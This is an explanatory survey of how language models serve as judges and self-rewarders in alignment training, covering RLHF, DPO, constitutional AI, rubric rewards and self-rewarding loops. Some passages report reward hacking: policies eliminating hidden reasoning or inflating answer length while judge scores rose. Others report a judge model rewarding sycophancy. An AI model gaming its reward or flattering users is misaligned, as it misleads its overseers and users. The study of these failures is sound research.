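# Language models as judges and self-rewarders in alignment training

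## How a model's judgement becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it broad knowledge but does not teach it to follow instructions, so developers add a second stage, post-training, in which the model writes answers and some signal separates the good ones from the bad. For open-ended work, that signal used to come mostly from people paid to compare answers, but much of it now comes from language models. Developers call the model in training the policy, the language model they prompt to grade its answers the judge, and the grades AI feedback. Sometimes the policy and the judge are the same model.

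The judge model replaces people in an older training procedure, and that procedure determines most of what the judge can and cannot do.

### Training from human preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the policy learned to imitate those answers. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the policy's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one.

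People cannot rank every answer that a policy writes during a long training run. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a number, to predict the contractors' choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

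The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO shifts the policy's probabilities towards the answers that scored well. A penalty grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. On other kinds of answer, the policy can find text that scores highly but reads badly. Such a rise in the measured reward without a rise in quality is called reward hacking. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

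The procedure is heavy, though. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy of it, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the last two. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against drift gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, that term cancels. The policy's probabilities can therefore stand where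 the Bradley–Terry model has rewards, and the whole procedure shrinks to one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \beta \log\Big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big)$$

- $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $y_w$ is the answer with the better label (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other (the loser).
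- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the frozen reference copy.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near that copy.
- $s(y)$ takes the place of the reward. It is positive if the policy now gives the answer a higher probability than the copy does, and negative if lower.

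At the start, the policy equals its reference copy, so $s$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to 0.626. The gradient gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly than to pairs it already orders correctly.

### Putting a model in the rater's place

Neither method depends on who supplied the labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) kept the procedure of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and changed only the rater, from a person to a language model. The term RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, comes from Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI, a method in which the judge applies written principles. In the 2023 study, the judge received a text and two candidate summaries, wrote out its reasons,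 and then answered "1" or "2". The researchers used the probabilities of those two answers as the label. Because judges tend to favour a position, they repeated the query with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results.

Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. The two trained policies tied when compared directly. On a test of harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless for the policy trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels, and 64% for the starting policy.

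Model judges first appealed because they were cheaper than human labellers. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. The gap has since widened. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) puts an AI label at less than a cent and a human label at one dollar to more than ten. Model judges are also faster, because they can score answers during training without waiting for a round of human labelling.

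A more ambitious reason to use a model as a judge is that people cannot grade some work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that human ability may limit any reward model trained on human preferences, and that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback. The comparisons with human labels cannot test whether models can provide such feedback, since they cover only tasks that people can grade. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the judge with an external check, such as a known answer or a unit test, but no such check exists for medical advice or an essay.

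The substitution also changes the kind of error in the labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is "low-noise and high-bias". Random errors largely cancel over thousands of pairs, but a systematic error, such as favoring confident prose, pushes the policy in the same direction every time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares the textbook's title, describes the swap as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with an AI proxy, and treats how the proxy's bias affects later training as a central question.

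### What a verdict looks like

Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float?" Answer A reads, "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it." Answer B reads, "Ice is colder than the water around it, and cold things are lighter." Developers can ask a judge about these answers in four ways.

| Format | Instruction to the judge | Verdict | What training receives |
|---|---|---|---|
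| Score | Rate the answer from 1 to 10 | A: 9, B: 4 | Rewards of 9 and 4, or the pair "A over B" |
| Choice | Which answer is better? | A | The pair "A over B" |
| Yes or no | Is the explanation correct? | A: yes, B: no | Rewards of 1 and 0 |
| Rubric | Does it mention lower density (5 points), mention expansion on freezing (3), stay under 40 words (1), put floating down to cold (−2)? | A meets the first three, B the last two | 9/9 = 1 for A, −1/9 ≈ −0.11 for B |

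A judge's score can be fractional. In one variant, Lee and colleagues averaged the scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so a judge that gives 60% to a 9 and 40% to an 8 returns 8.6. Yuan and colleagues sampled each score three times and took the average. Their policy wrote four answers per prompt, and the highest and lowest scorers became a preference pair for DPO, unless they tied. A judge's choices between answers can also become graded rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge votes eight times, and an answer that wins six votes earns 0.75. For rubrics, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) have the judge mark each criterion true or false in *Grad2Reward*. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights, as in the last row above.

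Whether a judge scores answers or chooses between them affects the result. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that models agree with people more closely when choosing than when scoring. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that the number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring avoids this problem, but scores can miss small differences and shift when developers change the judge model. The two formats can also disagree. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 and still fail to choose the first in a direct comparison. The judge may also rank A over B and B over C without ranking A over C.

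All four formats compress the model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues object that a single true or false discards most of what the judge computed to reach it, including which part of a long answer determined the verdict. For example, Answer B's fault is in its second half, but a reward of 0 applies equally to every word.

Developers must also decide what to give the judge, whatever the format. A judge that receives a correct solution only has to compare the answer with it. A reference-free judge receives only the question and the answer, so rejecting B requires some knowledge of physics.

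### Measuring a judge

Discrimination accuracy is the general name for how well a judge separates better answers from worse ones, measured against a trusted standard. The standard may be a known solution or the choices of human raters. Take 100 correct and 100 wrong answers and two invented judges that accept or reject each one:

| | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
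|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 30 | 10 | 90 |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, which is 90% for the lenient judge and 70% for the strict one. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is 30% for the lenient judge and 10% for the strict one. Both judges get 160 of the 200 verdicts right, an accuracy of 80%, yet they would train a policy differently. A quarter of the answers that the lenient judge accepts are wrong, compared with an eighth for the strict judge.

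Judges that compare answers are measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the standard does. Guessing scores 50%. Pairwise accuracy can also be calculated for a judge that only accepts or rejects, if a coin toss decides between answers that get the same verdict. For one correct and one wrong answer drawn at random, it equals one half plus half the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. Both judges above score 80%, so pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish them either.

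The false-positive rate matters separately because a policy in training can learn to produce the wrong answers that the judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) derives an upper bound on this rate for a judge that has no reference answer, solves each problem independently, and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. If it solves 70% of them, it can accept at most 30% of the wrong answers. A higher measured rate means that the submitted answer has influenced the verdict.

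Human choices are an inconsistent standard for measuring a model's judgement, because people often disagree with one another. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the contractors' preferences with 72% accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' study, the largest judge matched human choices between summaries 78% of the time, and the smallest did so 63% of the time.

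A judge's agreement with people is only a rough guide to the quality of the resulting policy. Average accuracy does not show whether the judge's errors cancel or add up. When Lee and colleagues improved the judge's prompt, agreement with people rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, and evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the earlier one 59% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate on held-out human preferences, at 74.2% against 77.9%. The smallest judge was 15 points less accurate than the largest, but the policy trained on its labels still beat the starting policy 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% for the largest judge. After a correction for summary length, both win rates were 59%.

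### Three arrangements of judge and policy

The word "self-improvement" gets attached to experiments that differ in where their new information comes from.

When a stronger model judges a weaker one, as in Lee and colleagues' main experiments, the weaker model can learn distinctions that only the judge could draw. They note that training a reward model on a model's labels is a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's abilities to another. Success in this setup is weak evidence that a model can improve by its own judgement.

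Using a fixed copy of the model to judge its successors removes that source. Zhang and colleagues freeze a copy of the initial policy and have it grade every later version, reasoning that models often judge responses better than they write them. This keeps the standard fixed throughout training, along with the copy's blind spots. Lee and colleagues tested this kind of setup on helpful dialogue, with the same model as judge and starting policy, and evaluators preferred the trained policy's responses 66% of the time. Their smallest judge for summaries was the same size as the policy but not a copy of it, because the policy had already had extra training on summaries.

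In the third arrangement, a model judges its own answers. Yuan and colleagues have each new version of the model write and grade the answers that train the next, so the judge can improve or get worse along with the policy. The loop has no fixed standard for detecting a decline.

In all three, the training signal holds no more information about quality than the judge's verdicts do. The DPO loss contains two answers and a label, and only the label indicates which answer is better. If the label on the ice example were swapped, the same arithmetic would train the policy to say that cold things are lighter. The same limit applies to rewards in reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training against a judge that read the policy's answers but never its hidden reasoning, whose length began to drift. When the developers added a reward for the shortest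 reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score kept improving. A milder version, which aimed at a target length, still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition used as a test, by more than 25 points. A policy may bring its own knowledge to training, and thousands of noisy verdicts can together reveal a difference that no single verdict shows reliably.

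## Judges that work from written principles and rubrics

A judge's instructions partly determine what it rewards. Under the simplest prompt, the judge chooses the better answer by its own standard of quality. Developers who want more control write down what counts as good, either as general principles or as a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge applies to each answer. People can also read and edit a written standard. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, pointed out that nobody can understand the combined effect of tens of thousands of human preference labels, even when developers publish them.

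### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. They started from a model they had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it usually complied with harmful requests. They then wrote 16 principles about harm, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage, the model rewrites its own answers:

1. The researchers give it a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. In their example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the model recommends an app for the purpose.
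2. They ask the model to criticise its answer in the terms of a principle drawn at random. It replies that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. They ask for a rewritten answer without the harm. The new version advises against the break-in.
4. They repeat the criticism and the rewriting with freshly drawn principles, until each prompt has four revisions.
5. They fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests so that the result stays useful.

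The second stage uses AI feedback. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate pretrained model acts as judge and receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the answers marked (A) and (B). Under one such principle, the judge picks the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge's probabilities for (A) and (B) become the label.

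Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these comparisons and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning. The method therefore replaced human judges only for harm.

The researchers also let the judge reason before it chose. Its reasoning usually committed it to one answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting every label to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better. This preserves the judge's choice but greatly reduces its confidence. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model matches a label of $p$ when the two scores differ by $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so a label of 0.97 requires a gap of about 3.5, while a label of 0.6 requires a gap of only 0.4.

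Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained entirely on human feedback. Part of that advantage may come from a change in the raters' instructions. When the human feedback was collected, the instructions had probably rewarded evasive answers, while crowdworkers in the final comparison were told to prefer answers that explained the model's objections.

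Training for too long produced reward hacking. Some policies became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance to most answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In response, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and drew on all 16 when labelling instead of relying on one.

### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI feedback, so it could not isolate the effect of changing the rater. Lee and colleagues isolated that effect in 2023. They used the large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge and trained their policies from the smallest version. The human labels came from existing OpenAI and Anthropic datasets. Human evaluators ranked the trained policies' answers without ties, except in the harmlessness test, where they rated each answer separately.

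In helpful dialogue, as on summaries, policies trained on AI labels and on human labels performed about equally well. Evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy to the starting policy 63% of the time, and the human-trained policy 64% of the time. In a direct comparison, the AI-trained policy won 52% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. On harmlessness, the judge agreed with the dataset's human labels on about 72% of pairs, yet evaluators rated the policy trained on its labels as safer than the one trained on human labels. Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone.

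The researchers also tried removing the reward model, which becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change. In this direct variant, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and that score, rescaled to between −1 and 1, is the reward during training.

With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, evaluators preferred the directly trained summariser to the starting policy 74% of the time, compared with 68% for one trained with a reward model fitted to the same judge's preferences. In a head-to-head comparison, evaluators preferred the direct variant 60% of the time. But direct training requires running the judge throughout, whereas the reward-model approach uses it only once, to label the data.

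### How a rubric becomes a reward

A single score from 1 to 10 combines accuracy, tone, completeness and anything else that affects the judge's rating. A rubric lists these as separate criteria. Developers can write one rubric for every prompt, or have a model write a new one for each prompt. They must also decide how the judge scores each criterion and how to combine the scores.

The rubric for the ice example used true or false, but some criteria do not apply to every answer. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out tasks in many steps, adds a third verdict for situations that never arose. When its judge finds a violation, it must quote the offending action word for word. The prompt also forbids guessing whether the agent eventually succeeded, so that a verdict on one behaviour does not become a second verdict on the outcome.

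Rubrics can also use graded levels, as *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) does in a rubric drawn from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models. One criterion covers responses to clever arguments for crossing a firm limit. An answer gets 0 if it does not waver, 1 if it concedes some ground, and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive. Each criterion covers a single behaviour, and a higher level always means more of it. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback therefore need separate criteria, because a single scale from soft to harsh would put the desirable behaviour in the middle.

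The ice example used a weighted sum of marks, with weights chosen by hand. Developers can instead estimate the weights from rankings of complete answers, or have the judge read the whole rubric and return one number. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, object to using one number for many criteria because the policy then gets no information about which criteria earned the reward.

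They also found that a fixed rubric stopped being useful during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write short fiction. Under a fixed rubric, its reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve.

Their alternative introduces the criteria one at a time, adding a new one every 100 training steps. The policy writes a group of $G$ stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model compares them in pairs on each active criterion. A story's reward for criterion $m$ is the share of the other stories that it beats:

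$$R^{(m)}(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j \text{ on criterion } m\,]$$

The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. Suppose three criteria are active and a prompt has four stories. One story might score as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Other stories beaten | Contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
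| Oldest | 1/4 | 3 of 3 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 1 of 3 | 0.08 |
| Newest | 1/2 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |

The story's reward is about 0.67. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward, so only differences within the group matter. With absolute scores, those differences disappear once every story scores near the maximum. Comparisons still produce winners and losers, but a judge with poor taste will continue to choose them badly.

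Motwani and colleagues report that the policy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. On FictionBench, it beat the starting model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a policy trained on absolute rubric scores. On a second writing benchmark, the two policies scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3 points, and the starting model scored 77.0. Another language model, GPT-5.2, chooses the winners on FictionBench, so the human evaluation is stronger evidence that the stories improved. People preferred the trained policy's work to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. The method also raised scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, by 14.6%.

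### What models leave out when they write the standard

Developers increasingly ask models to write grading standards as well as apply them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that can recognise acceptable answers can also list all of them. In one experiment, they gave models 15 words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. The models either judged each word individually or listed all the words that qualified. A program can check the rule, so no model had to grade the results.

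The researchers measured both tasks, judging and listing, by F1, which combines the share of accepted words that qualify with the share of qualifying words that the model accepts. A perfect score is 1. From the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 72-billion-parameter one, judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so the gap between the two tasks narrowed only from 0.34 to 0.29.

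The same models could turn the rule into a working program almost perfectly, with an F1 of about 0.99, so they failed at listing everything that satisfied the rule, not at interpreting it.

In programming, a task description rarely amounts to a rule that a model can copy. Models that judged solutions well, with F1 between 0.74 and 0.90, wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. These suites often enforced requirements that were not in the task description.

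Omissions are also hard to notice, because a reviewer can challenge a wrong item on a list but has to work out the list again to find a missing one. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Training a policy against a model-written key lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points on a task with a complete set of known answers and by 18.5 points on a synonym task, although the dictionary that supplied the reference answers for the synonym task was incomplete.

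These results come from models that wrote the standard in one attempt without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap on the word rules fell from 0.26 to 0.01, but its test suites did not improve. A more dependable remedy for code was to run each suite on a program known to be correct and discard any suite that rejected it. This cut wrongful rejections from 58–92% to at most 5%, but discarded most suites. The researchers could rescue many of those by replacing the wrong expected outputs with a reference program's outputs.

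The experiments covered word lists and code, not rubrics for essays or advice. In principle, a rubric that lists the features of a good answer has the same weakness, because it gives no credit for good features its author forgot.

### Model judges in production training

According to the announcement *Kimi K2*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its 2025 open-weight model on mathematics and competitive programming using external checks. On tasks without such checks, the model evaluated its own outputs. A model judge also filtered the records of simulated agents, keeping those that met the rubric for their task.

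Moonshot first trained the critic on a mixture of open-source and in-house preference data, as Breunig (2025) recounts in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*. The critic then compared pairs of answers against several rubrics. According to a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean, the core rubric covers clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, while stricter rules ban opening praise and self-justification. Moonshot added these rules to prevent reward hacking, and its staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of prompt.

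Moonshot kept training the critic on tasks with external checks while it trained the policy, so the critic changed along with the policy. Moonshot expected this to improve the critic's judgement on subjective tasks too, but its account of the method doesn't report the critic's error rate or any measurement of the expected improvement.

Anthropic has published the standard it trains towards. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic was already using a version before publishing it. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user, Richard Weiss, extracted such a text from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and that Askell then confirmed Anthropic had trained the model on it.

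The published version is more than 35,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), whereas the 2022 constitution had 16 short principles. It describes what Anthropic wants from Claude, but it contains no judge prompts, no numerical weights for competing principles, and no error rates for models that apply it, so readers cannot tell how much reward a particular answer would receive.

### Do the principles bind the judge?

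A written standard controls training only if the judge's verdicts follow it. Moonshot's design lets the critic weigh a rubric against its own prior preferences unless the company marks the rubric as mandatory. Even without such permission, a judge may rely mostly on its own preferences.

In early work, Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles used for revising answers had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. The model's criticisms of its answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. In large models, revising without any criticism worked about as well. When Lee and colleagues replaced a simple question about which answer was better with detailed rating instructions, the judge's agreement with people rose by 1.3 points on summaries and changed by less than one point on either kind of dialogue.

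Gaebler and colleagues tested more directly which behaviours a judge rewards when given a constitution. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into 329 criteria, and kept 89 that either varied enough across their test answers or were needed for the experiments. The judges were three open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored candidate answers on the 89 criteria. Separately, it ranked the candidates using the full constitution, repeatedly choosing the one that best followed it from those left.

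The researchers then looked for the weights that best explained each model's rankings. They gave every answer a reward equal to the weighted sum of its scores:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{89}\beta_k\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the answer's score on criterion $k$, and $\beta_k$ is that criterion's weight. At each step of a ranking, a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to $\exp(r)$. When two candidates remain, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. A positive weight means that a higher score on the criterion made an answer more likely to win, with the other scores held equal.

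One criterion measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Because praise can be deserved, the grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, obtained a new answer, and recorded how much closer the original answer was to what the user wanted. If a model rates a poem 3 out of 5 when the user is neutral and 5 when the user loves it, the difference counts as sycophancy.

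Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, while Qwen's was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Gaebler and colleagues report the direction of these weights but not their size, so the result does not show how strongly Gemma favoured sycophantic answers. The estimate also depends on the other 88 criteria, some of which may overlap with sycophancy, and on scores from the same model that produced the rankings. Still, it is a clear warning that a judge can have the whole standard in its prompt and produce rankings that favour something the standard discourages.

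Because the reward was a sum of named behaviours, the researchers could correct it. They subtracted a penalty for sycophancy and a matching one for contradicting users just to appear independent. They then fine-tuned each model on answers selected with the corrected reward, and tested it by having it rate the same text after the user claimed to like it and after the user claimed to dislike it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, including on a type of text absent from training. Some difference remained, partly because the grader's scores were imprecise.

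They also refitted the reward under a sign constraint, which prevented desirable behaviours from receiving negative weights and undesirable ones from receiving positive weights. The steering experiments gave qualitatively similar results. For Gemma, the constraint rules out a reward for sycophancy but does not guarantee a penalty, because the weight can be zero.

In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias, and so did the policies trained with them. Policies trained with rubric rewards changed little, with or without the sign constraint, because the rubric's criteria were narrow. They could measure whether a model treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, so the reward could do little to favour the stereotype.

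In all these experiments, the reward only selected among existing answers. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a rubric, because the policy keeps writing new answers and can drift towards behaviours that raise its score but aren't among the criteria.

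## One model as writer and judge

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues had the policy, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, grade its own answers instead of using a frozen judge. Because grading an answer is also an instruction-following task, they expected the model to grade better as it got better at following instructions, and the better grades to train a still better policy.

The plan depends on two improvements, one in the answers and one in the judging. Later experiments often found the first without the second.

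### The self-rewarding loop

The model needed some skill at both jobs before it could start. It got this from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect examples of answering. The researchers took 3,200 prompts with top-ranked human answers.
2. Collect examples of judging. Open Assistant ranks several human answers to a prompt but contains no scores or reasons. A model fine-tuned only on the answering examples therefore wrote a short justification and a score out of five for each answer. The researchers kept its verdicts where the scores matched the human ranking, and removed some of the many 4s. This left 1,630 examples for training.
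3. Fine-tune Llama 2 on both sets, which produces the first model.
4. Generate new prompts that resemble the old ones.
5. Have the current model write four answers to each prompt and grade them, then pair the best with the worst.
6. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then return to step 4 with the new model.

Under the scoring prompt, an answer earns one point for relevance, a second for covering much of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. Clear, well-organised writing earns a fourth, and expert quality with nothing superfluous earns a fifth.

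Suppose that step 4 produces the prompt "Why are my basil plant's leaves turning yellow?" One round might go like this, with invented answers and scores:

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blames overwatering and explains how to check the soil | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | None |
| B: lists overwatering, poor light and lack of nitrogen, with a test for each | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | Winner |
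| C: "Probably too much water." | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | None |
| D: recommends watering twice a day | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 | Loser |

DPO raises the probability of B relative to D. The training pair doesn't include the scores, so a small difference in score counts as much as a large one. If the judge had given A one more point and B one fewer, A would have been the preferred response.

The improvement depended on the losing answers. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that the judge had given full marks, without any losing answers, the model did no better than one trained on the human answers alone.

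All the preference labels came from the model's own judgments, but the experiment did not show a model improving in isolation, because outside models also took part. A fixed chat version of Llama 2 wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round of DPO by comparing answers from successive saved copies of the model.

### Did the answers improve?

Yuan and colleagues trained their model in three iterations. The first fine-tuned it on seed data, and only the second and third used its own judgments, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs respectively.

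| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Correct on GSM8K | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | – | – | 50.7% | 65.1% |
| First (answers and judging) | 9.94% | 1,092 characters | 60.3% | 78.7% |
| Second (one self-rewarding round) | 15.38% | 1,552 characters | 59.3% | 80.4% |
| Third (two self-rewarding rounds) | 20.44% | 2,552 characters | 57.7% | 81.7% |

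The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests on which GPT-4 chooses between the model's answer and one from GPT-4 Turbo. On the early 2024 leaderboard, the third model scored above Claude 2 (17.19%) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). GPT-4 also compared the third model directly with the second on 256 other prompts. It preferred the third model's answer on 47.7% of them and the second's on 12.5%, and the rest were ties.

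Answers more than doubled in length over the same period. Model judges tend to favour long answers, so a GPT-4 grader may reward the same lengthening that the model's own judge has been reinforcing. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found clear signs of this when they ran the method on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over three self-rewarding rounds, its raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length, rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%.

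The original study has some evidence that doesn't rely on GPT-4. The researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too favoured the later models over the model fine-tuned on answers alone, by a growing margin. The sample is small, and people may also prefer longer answers.

Tests with answer keys show no general gain in ability. Over the two self-rewarding rounds, accuracy fell slightly on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a science test. It stayed at 69% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversations out of ten, the score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their prompts contained too little reasoning and the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

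Two rounds on one model can't show how long such gains last. The researchers expected the gains to level off, and left safety testing and the study of reward hacking for later work.

### Did the judge improve?

The judge's agreement with human rankings rose by 16.6 points. The seed examples of judging, which the researchers had filtered using human rankings, accounted for 13.6 of those points, and the two self-rewarding rounds added the other 3.0. The test set held 541 answers, a little under three per prompt, or roughly 500 pairs. On that estimate, each round changed the outcome of about ten pairs or fewer.

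Results on other measures were mixed. The judge's scores correlated more closely with human rankings after both rounds, but the share of its perfect scores that went to people's favourite answer rose from 41.5% to 44.3% and then fell to 43.2%. All these tests used answers written by people, but in training the judge graded answers written by the model.

The wording of the scoring prompt affected agreement with human rankings far more than either round of training did. The model fine-tuned only on answers reached 65.1% agreement with the prompt that told it to add up points. Another prompt, also with a five-point scale, told it to choose the description that best fitted the whole answer. Agreement then fell to 26.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and the scores had a slight negative correlation with human rankings. Yuan and colleagues think the model could not easily break the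 single choice into separate questions about quality.

The judging examples also let the model generate enough data for each round of training. When the researchers left them out, the model often ignored the scoring format or gave almost everything a 4, so most prompts produced no usable pair. The two rounds had only 541 and 429 training pairs, and the resulting models performed much worse than those trained with the judging examples.

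### Training the judge as well

After the seed stage, this loop doesn't train the model directly on judging. Wu, Yuan and colleagues argued in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that the judge would therefore stop improving and limit the policy's improvement. They gave the model a third role, meta-judge, in which it compares two of its own verdicts on the same answer.

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions, and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' judging data. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. Those scores supplied preference pairs of answers, as before. The new step builds preference pairs of verdicts:

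1. For each prompt, select the answer whose 11 scores vary most, since the judge is least certain there.
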